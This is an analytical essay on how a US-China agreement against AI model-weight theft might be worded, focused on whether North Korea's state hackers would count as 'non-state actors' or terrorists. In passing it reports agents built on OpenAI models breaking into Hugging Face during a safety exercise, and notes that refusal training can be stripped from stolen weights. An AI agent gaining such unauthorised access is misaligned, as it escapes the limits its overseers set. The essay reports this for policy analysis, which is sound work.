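# North Korea and the wording of agreements against AI model theft

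## North Korea's hackers and the AI agreements under discussion

An agreement against AI model theft is an arrangement between governments to keep powerful AI systems away from people who would steal and misuse them. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's frontier models (those among the most capable of their time), have published no such agreement. But they opened official talks on AI in 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described a similar aim, a protocol to stop "non-state actors" from obtaining the models.

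North Korea fits that phrase badly. Its hackers are among the most successful thieves on the internet, and they work for a government. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 defines a non-state actor as a person or group not acting under the lawful authority of any state. American officials have long called North Korea a rogue state, but that is a political label without a legal definition. China promised in a 1961 treaty to help North Korea if it is attacked. The United States and China would have to agree on wording that covers hackers from a country that one treats as an outlaw and the other as an ally.

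### What a thief of model weights gets

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and turns the result back into text, a fragment of a word at a time. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict enormous quantities of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve the next prediction. Training is the expensive part, occupying thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, and the software that runs them is mostly generic and often free.

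The resulting file is small for what it cost to produce. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta gave to selected researchers in February 2023, had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, but a model thirty times as large would still fit on one ordinary hard drive.

About a week after Meta released LLaMA, someone posted the model's weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the file kept circulating because Meta had no technical way to recall it and everyone who had downloaded it could pass it on.

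Theft of a model's weights is hard to reverse. The owner still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. Most of a developer's control over a model also lies outside the weights. When customers use a model over the internet, it runs on the developer's machines, where staff can watch for dangerous requests, block accounts, correct faults and withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these controls. Developers do train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights, but researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training removes it.

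A stolen model loses value over time as newer models overtake it and as defenders repair the weaknesses it is good at finding, which they can do in the months after a theft. That limits the damage, but the thief still has the model, so any promise between governments about theft has to work before one happens.

### What Washington and Beijing have put on record

China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years before the talks resumed, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

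US-China talks on AI resumed with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder 2026, Reuters) gave the purpose as keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the models. The AI Safety in China newsletter quoted Bessent on talks "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors".

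These versions would lead to different treaty clauses. To "get hold of" a model suggests possessing it, as a thief does by copying the weights. To "exploit" one also covers a paying customer who uses a developer's own service for a crime without obtaining the weights. "Proliferation" is a term from nuclear policy, where it covers deliberate supply as well as theft. All three versions put the same limit on who counts as the dangerous party.

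The limit made sense given officials' concerns that month. Anthropic, an American AI company, had recently built a model called Mythos that exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to fix them. Lawder wrote that officials feared "non-state, criminal, or terrorist organizations" would use the model to disrupt markets and the financial system. That list leaves out hostile governments, though a government that robs financial institutions would have at least as much use for such a model.

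Bessent's phrase about AI and non-state actors came from a television interview, and nobody on the Chinese side is on record as adopting it. The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), doesn't mention AI. It does say that the two presidents "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize" North Korea, but nothing connects that line to Bessent's remark.

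On 19 May, Beijing confirmed the talks in broader terms. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he spoke of promoting the technology's development and improving its governance. He did not mention theft, proliferation or non-state actors.

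Some Chinese specialists shared part of Bessent's concern. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views the AI Safety in China newsletter summarised, counted the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the risks that cross borders, and recommended narrow cooperation where interests overlap. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed terrorist misuse as a risk. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University attached the condition that China not be "folded passively" into frameworks for risk assessment or compliance that the United States defined alone. Bessent had told CNBC that the plan was to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models' safeguards and "roll those out to the world". Cai's objection applies to the wording of an agreement, since a term like "rogue state" is an American definition of the kind she opposed.

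The next step came around President Xi's state visit to Washington, when American and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* carries a statement from China's Commerce Ministry, which placed the AI dialogue, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, within those economic and trade consultations and said that a first session had already taken place. Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the leaders' own conversation, Xi proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. On its face, that phrase is wider than Bessent's because it covers what someone does with AI without limiting who does it.

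Each government then issued its own summary of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two AI passages side by side. They are nearly identical, with a few revealing differences.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
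| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Model theft, non-state actors, North Korea | Absent from the AI passage | Absent from the AI passage |

The difference over the name is odd, because the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that claim, but the Chinese text uses "AI", as does Xinhua's brief announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The choice of term has no practical effect, but it suggests how much harder the two governments would find it to agree on a shared word for North Korea.

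The passages commit the parties to talk and to set up a line of communication, but not to guard model weights or act against anyone who steals them. The governments did not define "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The theft of a frontier model could plausibly count as one. Stan also quoted a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a position that leaves limited room for detailed obligations.

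Outside experts have mostly imagined a different kind of incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. One such case had occurred in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI.

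The theft of model weights doesn't fit well with these examples. When weights are copied, nothing malfunctions and no hospital goes offline, and the harm may come months later or never. A channel built to report accidents would therefore report the theft late. Triolo also gives reasons to doubt that reporting would be quick, since each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An American company that reported a newly stolen model would be giving Beijing a description of its own security weaknesses.

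By November, Bessent's emphasis had shifted from keeping models away from non-state actors, his headline aim in May. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised his prepared remarks of 10 November and did not report that aim among his goals. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems".

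Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. In May he had presented China as a partner against third parties. Treating Chinese models as the danger is a less promising basis for a joint rule on theft.

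Even the military understanding rests on Bessent's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted on 24 November that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account of the summit promised greater cooperation on AI. The American side had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg's report appeared, carried by The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

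It is uncertain whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The Reuters and Bloomberg reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents but mention no separate session led by Bessent and He. The two governments may have counted the summit as the next exchange, held a session without announcing it, or missed the date.

### Who North Korea's hackers are

Security companies track North Korean hackers as several groups under separate names. The US Treasury treats the main ones as parts of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's foreign intelligence service. In September 2019 the Treasury imposed sanctions on three of them, known as Lazarus Group, Bluenoroff and Andariel, saying that the North Korean government controls them. It added a fourth, Kimsuky, in November 2023. North Korea denies running hacking operations.

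The groups have different jobs. Bluenoroff, according to the US Treasury, exists to earn money for a government that sanctions have cut off from ordinary trade. Kimsuky gathers political intelligence, much of it from people who work on Korean affairs. Andariel targets technology. In July 2024 American, British and South Korean agencies warned that it was stealing technical information from defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations to advance North Korea's weapons programmes, and said that it paid for this espionage partly with ransoms from American hospitals. A profit motive is therefore poor evidence that a North Korean hacker is a private criminal.

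In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest known theft of its kind at the time. Within a week, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea. The FBI has also blamed North Korea for an October 2026 theft from Binance, another large exchange.

Stolen cryptocurrency is easier to trace than stolen model weights. Most cryptocurrencies record each transfer on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the money and exchanges can freeze what reaches them. Even so, two months after the Bybit theft, the company's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said less than 4% of the stolen funds had been frozen. Stolen weights leave no such public record, and a thief does not have to move them through an exchange.

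In October 2025 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reported that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. It judged the country's cyber programme to be approaching those of China and Russia in sophistication. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed the team in 2024 after a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The other ten members are all American allies or close partners, and China, which is not a member, has no obligation to accept the team's findings. Still, the thefts make it hard to dismiss North Korea as a minor threat to AI companies, which have had far less time than banks to learn how to protect what they own.

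North Korean hackers already use AI. In September 2025 Genians, a South Korean security company, reported that the hacking group Kimsuky had used ChatGPT to help produce a fake South Korean military identity card. Kimsuky has also reportedly run AI models on machines it controls. OpenAI can close the ChatGPT accounts of people it suspects of working for North Korea, and has done so, but a developer cannot cut off a group that has a model's weights and runs them on its own machines.

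Running a model locally does not imply that it was stolen. Many developers in China and the United States publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download, including hackers. By stealing a closed model, North Korea could gain capabilities that the best published models lack. Those capabilities are valuable to hackers who break into financial companies when the closed model is unusually good at finding software flaws, as Mythos was.

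North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen frontier model weights, but a company may fail to notice such a theft or may prefer not to announce it. In the closest public case, which the US Justice Department described in June 2025, remote technology workers in a North Korean revenue scheme obtained export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment containing AI. Limited computing power may restrict what North Korea could do with a stolen frontier model, because running one at scale or training it further takes many advanced chips.

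As Bessent worded it in May, his protocol would require the United States and China to keep models from criminals and terrorists who act for themselves. North Korea's hackers act for the government of a UN member state, and they have the skill and motive to steal the models the protocol is meant to protect. What wording would cover them?

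## Why "non-state actor" does not cover a government's own hackers

Bessent did not define "non-state actors" when he talked about AI on television. The best-known legal definition is in Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004 to deal with weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda had been trying to obtain such weapons, and investigators had recently exposed the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's black market in nuclear technology. Existing treaties bound governments but barely covered terrorists or smugglers, so the Council ordered every state to stop supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw their attempts to get them.

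A footnote to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" while carrying out activities within the resolution's scope. The definition applies only to that resolution, so the drafters of an AI agreement could choose another. If they left the term undefined, lawyers would read it in its ordinary sense, which excludes intelligence officers. The UN definition leaves more room to cover North Korea's hackers, because one could argue that the state's authority for their theft was not "lawful".

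### The definition phrase by phrase

"Individual or entity" covers a lone hacker, a criminal gang or a registered company, whatever their nationality. Motive doesn't matter either. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that the definition covers people who act for money as well as those who act for a political cause. A government ministry is also an entity, so this phrase alone excludes nobody.

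The phrase "lawful authority of any State" excludes a government's own hackers. Ahlström calls this the key element and reads it to mean that a non-state actor is someone no state has legally authorised to carry out the activity. Because the phrase says "any", authorisation from one state is enough to exclude a person. A North Korean hacker who works in a Chinese city without China's permission can still be acting under North Korea's authority. North Korea joined the UN in 1991, so its statehood is not in question, although the United States has no diplomatic relations with it.

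The last phrase, on activities that "come within the scope", makes the label depend on what a person is doing at the time, so it isn't permanent. For example, a scientist at a government laboratory acts under state authority when she builds a weapon component for the army, but not when she sells the same component to a private buyer.

The resolution covers weapons of mass destruction, the missiles that carry them and "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could help someone design such weapons. Model weights do not obviously fit. The United States put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its export control list in January 2025, but said four months later that it would withdraw the rule. A government that listed them again could argue that the resolution covers some models, though Ahlström points out that the Council never specified whose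 national list counts.

### When an act counts as the act of a state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for a breach of international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. A state is responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to it, so any claim against a government depends on legal attribution.

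Under Article 4, anything a state organ such as a ministry, an army unit or an intelligence agency does in its official capacity is an act of the state, regardless of the rank of the person who does it. Under Article 7, this remains true when officials exceed their powers or disobey orders.

Article 8 covers people outside the government. Their conduct counts as the state's if they carry it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This is a high threshold. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

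Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, and from that point the court treated it as an act of the state. Quietly benefiting from a crime is not enough, so a government that buys stolen weights and says nothing has not adopted the theft, although it is responsible for its own purchase.

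The Commission's articles identify the government that must answer for an act, while the Council's definition in Resolution 1540 identifies the people every government must legislate against. The two usually classify an act the same way, but they can differ over an official who exceeds his powers. Article 7 makes his act the state's, yet he arguably had no lawful authority for it.

### An intelligence officer, an IT worker and a broker

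Suppose an officer of the Reconnaissance General Bureau breaks into an American developer's network and copies a model's weights on orders. The bureau is an organ of the North Korean state, so Article 4 makes the theft North Korea's act. The government's usual denial doesn't change this legally, but it means investigators have to establish who the officer is. On the ordinary reading of Resolution 1540, he acts under state authority and is therefore not a non-state actor. A clause limited to non-state actors would not cover him, even though he is the most capable thief in the case.

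Cover identities make a government's responsibility for hacking harder to prove. *Hidden Enablers*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Park Jin Hyok, a member of Lazarus Group who worked for Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company based in China. Under Article 8, hacking by a company on a government's instructions counts as the government's act. Lawyers then need evidence of those instructions, whereas for a uniformed officer, evidence of his position would be enough.

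North Korea's remote IT workers are harder to classify as state or non-state actors. CSIS describes North Koreans who pose as Chinese, Russian or African nationals, find remote jobs with foreign companies and take payment in cryptocurrency. It cites a UN estimate that the scheme earns the government up to $600 million a year. Giving the government part of their wages doesn't by itself make the workers its agents in law, since people everywhere pay taxes. The stronger evidence that they act for the state is that North Korea sends them abroad to earn this money.

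Even so, authority to earn wages does not obviously include authority to steal. If a superior in Pyongyang told the worker to copy his employer's model weights, Article 8 attributes the theft to North Korea, and he is not a non-state actor on the ordinary reading. If he copied them on his own initiative to sell for himself, he is a non-state actor. The same uncertainty applies to the Californian defence contractor whose export-controlled files reached workers in a North Korean revenue scheme. The workers may have taken the job to get the files or found them by chance, and the company's logs would look the same either way. A protocol on non-state actors would therefore apply to a thief who acted for himself but not to one who followed orders, and the victim could not tell which it was dealing with.

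A private broker who buys stolen weights and resells them is clearly a non-state actor, because no state has authorised him. His profit motive is irrelevant. Ahlström reports that some governments cited new anti-terrorism laws as proof that they complied with Resolution 1540, and that the committee monitoring the resolution cautioned that it covers all non-state actors, not only terrorists.

Nobody is known to have brokered stolen frontier weights, but North Korea already uses private intermediaries to launder stolen cryptocurrency. According to CSIS, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit found that about $37.6 million in cryptocurrency linked to North Korea passed through Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, between 2021 and 2025. It also found signs of direct ties between Huione executives and North Korean actors. Dealing with a government doesn't by itself make a business its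 agent. But if the government directed a particular transaction, Article 8 could make it the state's act, and the broker could then argue that he too was acting under state authority.

The Khan network shows how hard that line is to draw. Ahlström treats it as an example of a non-state actor driven by money. Datan's (2005) history of the negotiations, *Security Council Resolution 1540*, finds it unclear whether the definition could have reached the network at all, because the network was closely tied to the Pakistani state and someone had deliberately blurred the lines of authority to keep denial plausible. They disagree more about the facts of Khan's authority than about the meaning of the words. A government that wants to hide its role behind a private thief has good reason to create the same confusion.

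### Could "lawful" reach an intelligence officer?

There is a serious argument that the definition already covers some government employees. The Council wrote "lawful authority" rather than "authority", and the extra word presumably has a purpose. UN members have agreed in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over other treaties. Since 2006 the Council has ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. On this argument, no North Korean ministry can lawfully authorise what the state may not lawfully do. An official who smuggles missile parts would therefore lack lawful authority and be a non-state actor, as would a hacker who steals a model to advance the missile programme.

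This reading is attractive in practice because it would stop a government from shielding a smuggler by giving him an official post or a contract. It would also let Washington apply Bessent's phrase to North Korea without changing it.

This argument is narrow, though, because the Council has not forbidden the theft of AI models, by North Korea or anyone else. It covers only a theft that serves something the Council has forbidden, such as the missile programme. It would not cover a hacker who stole a model to rob banks, unless the prosecutor could show that the money funded missiles. Whether the thief counted as a non-state actor would then depend on what the thief's superiors meant to do with the model, which victims tend to learn very late.

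The rest of the resolution also fits the argument badly. Paragraph 1 forbids states to support non-state actors who seek the weapons. If North Korea's weapons officials were non-state actors, the Council would have ordered a government not to support its own staff. Paragraph 2 would require the same government to pass laws against them. Both results are possible, but this would be a roundabout way to tell a state to disarm, and the Council has told North Korea to do so directly in other resolutions. Ahlström's plainer reading already gives "lawful" a use, because it separates a person with legal authorisation from a corrupt official or a proxy with only informal approval.

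The wide reading also faces a more general objection from the law of state responsibility, which exists because states break rules through their officials. If officials lost state authority by acting illegally, no state could ever commit a wrongful act. A defender of the wide reading can fairly answer that the footnote applies only to Resolution 1540 and need not follow the general law, so the text is not conclusive. The drafting history is stronger evidence against the wide reading.

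The Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004) reproduces the American draft of 24 March 2004, which already contained the final wording of the definition of "non-state actor". It also includes remarks that John Negroponte, the American ambassador, made to reporters that day. He said that many agreements already bound states to standards of behaviour, and that the gap concerned weapons reaching non-state actors, "who of course are not parties to such treaties". He was contrasting governments with everyone else, and he did not suggest that a government's own officials could count as non-state actors.

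Other governments voted on that understanding. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate on 22 April, Pakistan's ambassador Munir Akram recalled the sponsors' public assurance that they aimed only at proliferation by non-state actors, and worried that later decisions might widen the scope. He also complained that the footnote's definitions were "entirely unclear", but he asked about missiles and "related materials", not about who counted as a non-state actor. When the Council adopted the text six days later, at its *4956th meeting* (2004), Akram was reassured that it would not impose non-proliferation obligations on states. Russia's delegate said the resolution was aimed specifically at non-state actors acquiring the weapons.

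Several delegates saw that the divide between states and non-state actors was weak. Akram himself remarked that states seeking weapons had often used non-state actors. Spain's ambassador, Inocencio Arias, objected to limiting the word "proliferation" to non-state actors, since states could proliferate too. The drafters therefore knew that governments used and supplied private parties, and they kept the narrow term anyway. This evidence is limited because the five permanent members negotiated in private for months and, as Ahlström notes, no official record of the preparatory work exists. Interpreters have only public speeches and leaked drafts.

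If two governments adopted the wide reading in an AI agreement anyway, somebody would have to decide when an official's authority was unlawful. The United States could declare a North Korean officer a non-state actor, and China could do the same to an American intelligence officer who broke into a Chinese laboratory, arguing that the intrusion violated China's sovereignty. Neither would accept the other's ruling. The UN committee for Resolution 1540 works by consensus among all the Security Council's members, so China could block any finding against its ally North Korea.

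Calling the thief a non-state actor could also weaken the victims' legal position. To demand compensation from North Korea, or to take lawful countermeasures against it, the United States has to show that the theft was North Korea's act. Pyongyang could answer that, by Washington's own account, the thief was not working for the state. Drafters could prevent this by defining the term for one agreement only, as the Council did, but they would still be using "non-state" for people who are a concern because of their link to a state.

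### What the Brookings-Tsinghua essays leave out

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between American and Chinese experts. Its members have written the fullest joint discussion of the category Bessent used.

Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* covers threats from "individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organizations, or other malicious groups". He lists ways AI could help them, including automated cyberattacks that could destabilise a country's energy or financial system and phishing messages that convincingly impersonate a colleague. He also lists deepfakes, biological and chemical weapons, the collection of data on targets, attack planning and cheap autonomous drones. He warns that small groups without expertise may now be able to gain abilities that once belonged to armies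 and large states.

That concern explains why his list leaves out governments. He assumes that capable states already have these abilities. North Korea only partly fits this assumption. It has expert hackers and already phishes and robs financial companies, but it has no known frontier model of its own. Chan also writes mostly about tools that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. His main remedy is a shared set of limits on what deployed models will do, so that attackers cannot choose the least restrictive system in either country. But someone who has copied the weights can train those limits away.

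Two of his other proposals would be useful against North Korea if they weren't limited to non-state actors. He suggests that the two governments share information on people who try to misuse models, and that they keep an emergency channel open in case an attacker makes an attack look like another country's. North Korea's hackers already create that confusion. According to CSIS, the 2014 attack on South Korea's nuclear power company and the 2016 breach of its military cyber command both involved internet addresses in China.

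In his reply to Chan, Qi Haotian argues that the state and non-state worlds are connected. Models, data, skilled people and cloud computing cross borders, and private companies and individual developers often sit between government regulation and private use. He concludes that promises between governments will not be enough and that industry and research institutions have to take part. He also says AI misuse is dangerous partly because attacks are hard to attribute.

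Qi's point is about private actors whom governments regulate or depend on. He leaves out governments that employ people who look private, as North Korea does, which also blurs the line between state and private actors. One of his conditions for cooperation would still help. He wants the two countries to concentrate on specific dangerous uses, such as intrusions into core financial systems, without first agreeing on politics or values. A rule built that way would cover North Korea's bank hackers, unless its drafters then restricted it to non-state actors.

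Zheng Lefeng, also replying to Chan, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which mainly restrained states, also kept nuclear weapons from private groups indirectly. It did so through a system in which governments tightly controlled the critical materials and took on duties to regulate the institutions and companies within their borders, and the major powers came to agree that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that anyone can reproduce this system for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, and recommends that China and the United States agree on narrow red lines and then take them to the UN.

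According to Zheng, the nuclear regime aimed to stop weapons from spreading to new states as well as to private groups, but the AI version covers only private groups. A full analogy would also cover North Korea, the nuclear regime's most famous failure among states. It joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### Why the narrow term suits both governments

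Zheng gives the clearest reason for the omission, which is that the purpose of cooperation is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. Each government can agree to that without limiting its own laboratories, armed forces or intelligence services. Both have hacking operations they would not want to describe in a treaty, and a rule about thefts by states would apply to the two countries before it applied to North Korea.

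China has an additional problem because North Korea is its ally. CSIS calls China the country most closely linked to North Korea's cyber activities and identifies the north-eastern city of Shenyang as a hub for the hackers. A clause that covered North Korea's hackers would raise the awkward question of what Beijing does about foreign hackers on its own soil. The term "non-state actor" lets China avoid both that question and a public accusation against Pyongyang.

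The negotiations over Resolution 1540 are a precedent. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it go on because it had no ground in international law to seize the cargo. Washington then sought a Council resolution that would permit such seizures. Datan quotes a draft from December 2003 that called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation, with no limit on who the shipper was. China was the last permanent member to accept the resolution, and did so only after the sponsors removed the word "interdict". Its ambassador, Wang Guangya, confirmed in the open debate that they had done this at China's request. When a reporter asked Negroponte whether China had required this in return for its support, he moved on to other questions. The version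 about non-state actors passed by fifteen votes to none, without the provision most likely to affect North Korean cargo.

The term "non-state actor" lets Washington reach an agreement with Beijing while giving up little. American officials can pursue North Korea through their own sanctions and indictments without Chinese consent, and a clause about hostile states would invite Beijing to propose its own list of them. The unanimous vote in 2004 shows how easily governments can agree to act against people who don't work for any government.

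All this is an inference from old votes and unofficial essays, and Beijing has not adopted Bessent's phrase.

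## Why "terrorist" and "rogue state" are not shared terms

The United States lists North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism and has repeatedly called it a rogue state since the 1990s. These labels seem to fit North Korea better than "non-state actor" because they can apply to a government. But a treaty term only works if both parties would apply it to the same people. China and the United States have no common definition of terrorism, and "rogue state" comes from American foreign policy.

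### What the UN has agreed about terrorism

Governments have signed more than a dozen treaties against particular kinds of terrorist act, such as hijacking an aircraft, taking hostages or bombing a public place. Each treaty describes acts that its parties must make crimes, so they never had to agree on a general definition of terrorism. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly set up a committee that went on to draft a comprehensive convention on terrorism, which governments still have not finished.

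UN talks on defining terrorism are moving slowly. China, the United States and North Korea all spoke when the General Assembly's legal committee debated terrorism at its 2025 session. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, which summarizes the session, reports that several delegations wanted an agreed definition, while others thought it might be premature to call a negotiating conference because of "divergent views among States on a number of key concepts". A working group met twice, and the committee then recommended another for 2026 with the same task. In 2026 even the UN's general counter-terrorism strategy was no longer adopted by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records a vote of 140 to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against.

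Two of the long-running disputes are about people who fight a foreign occupation and about a state's own forces. The second bears directly on North Korea. A 2004 United Nations committee report records two competing texts of draft Article 18, one circulated by the coordinator of the talks and the other proposed by the members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference. The coordinator's text excludes whatever a state's military forces do in their official duties, as long as other rules of international law govern those acts. The Islamic Conference's text excludes such acts only if they conform with international law. Soldiers who kill civilians unlawfully break other rules, such as the laws of war, but under the Islamic Conference's text they might also be terrorists.

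Governments had already accepted the coordinator's approach in the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, and they did so again in the 2005 treaty on nuclear terrorism, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2014) reproduces. Article 4 of the 2005 treaty excludes what a state's military forces do in their official duties, provided that other rules of international law govern it, but adds that the exclusion doesn't make unlawful acts lawful. Article 1 defines military forces as armed forces organised under a state's own law for national defence or security, together with people who support them under their formal command, control and responsibility.

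An AI agreement that copied these articles would probably exclude North Korea's best hackers, as a clause on non-state actors would. American prosecutors describe the Reconnaissance General Bureau as a military intelligence agency, and an officer who copies model weights on orders is doing his official duty. A North Korean IT worker on a foreign company's payroll may have no formal place in a chain of command, in which case the exclusion would not protect him.

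A lawyer could reply that the exclusion applies only if other rules of international law govern the activity, and that governments disagree about how far international law regulates peacetime spying. If no such rule governs the theft of a model, the exclusion does not apply and the treaty covers the officer. This reply is sound, but it would make the clause depend on whether espionage breaks international law, a question neither Washington nor Beijing is keen to have anyone decide.

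Without an agreed definition, governments also apply the word to each other's armed forces. In a 2026 United Nations debate, Iran's delegate called attacks on its nuclear sites "tantamount to an act of nuclear terrorism". The 2005 convention leaves military operations of that kind to other law.

### Whether stealing a model could be terrorism

Even if the drafters dropped the exclusion for military forces, they would still have to show that theft is a terrorist act, which is difficult under the usual definitions.

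The nuclear terrorism convention applies to "any person", so an official can commit its offences. But the person must possess or use radioactive material, or attack a nuclear facility, and must intend to kill or seriously injure people, cause substantial damage to property or the environment, or, for some of the offences, force someone to act. Someone who copies a model to sell or use it has none of these aims, and the copying leaves the developer's original undamaged.

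National definitions of terrorism lead to the same result. The State Department's annual terrorism reports use a definition from American law, "premeditated, politically motivated violence" against noncombatant targets by subnational groups or clandestine agents. Clandestine agents can include a government's secret agents, so a North Korean intelligence officer can be a terrorist under this definition, but only if he commits violence. China's 2015 counter-terrorism law is broader in several ways, covering advocacy as well as action and attacks on property as well as on people. It still requires methods such as violence, destruction or intimidation, and quietly copying a file involves none of these.

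North Korea's hackers have committed acts closer to terrorism than the theft of model weights. In 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. They destroyed data and threatened violence against cinemas that showed the film, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Threatening the public to suppress a film has most of the elements of terrorism, but President Obama called the attack "cyber-vandalism". He promised to review whether to put North Korea back on the American terrorism list, but his administration did not do so. Andariel's ransomware attacks on hospitals endangered patients, but the hackers wanted money, and most definitions of terrorism require an aim such as frightening a population or coercing a government.

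A stolen model could still contribute to terrorism later. Article 2 of the nuclear convention makes it an offence to knowingly help a group commit any of the convention's other offences. An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule for anyone who passes a model to people they know are planning an attack. The rule would apply only after the weights had left the developer, and only if investigators could prove that the supplier knew of the plan.

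"Terrorist" would be a useful term in an AI agreement if the parties defined it by a list they both accept. The Security Council keeps a list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and the United States and China can both veto changes to it. They still disagree about particular names. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group on the Council's list, from one of its own terrorism lists because it saw no credible evidence that the group still existed. China protested. An agreement that used the Council's list would bar Islamic State from getting models, but not North Korea's intelligence service.

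### North Korea on the American terrorism list

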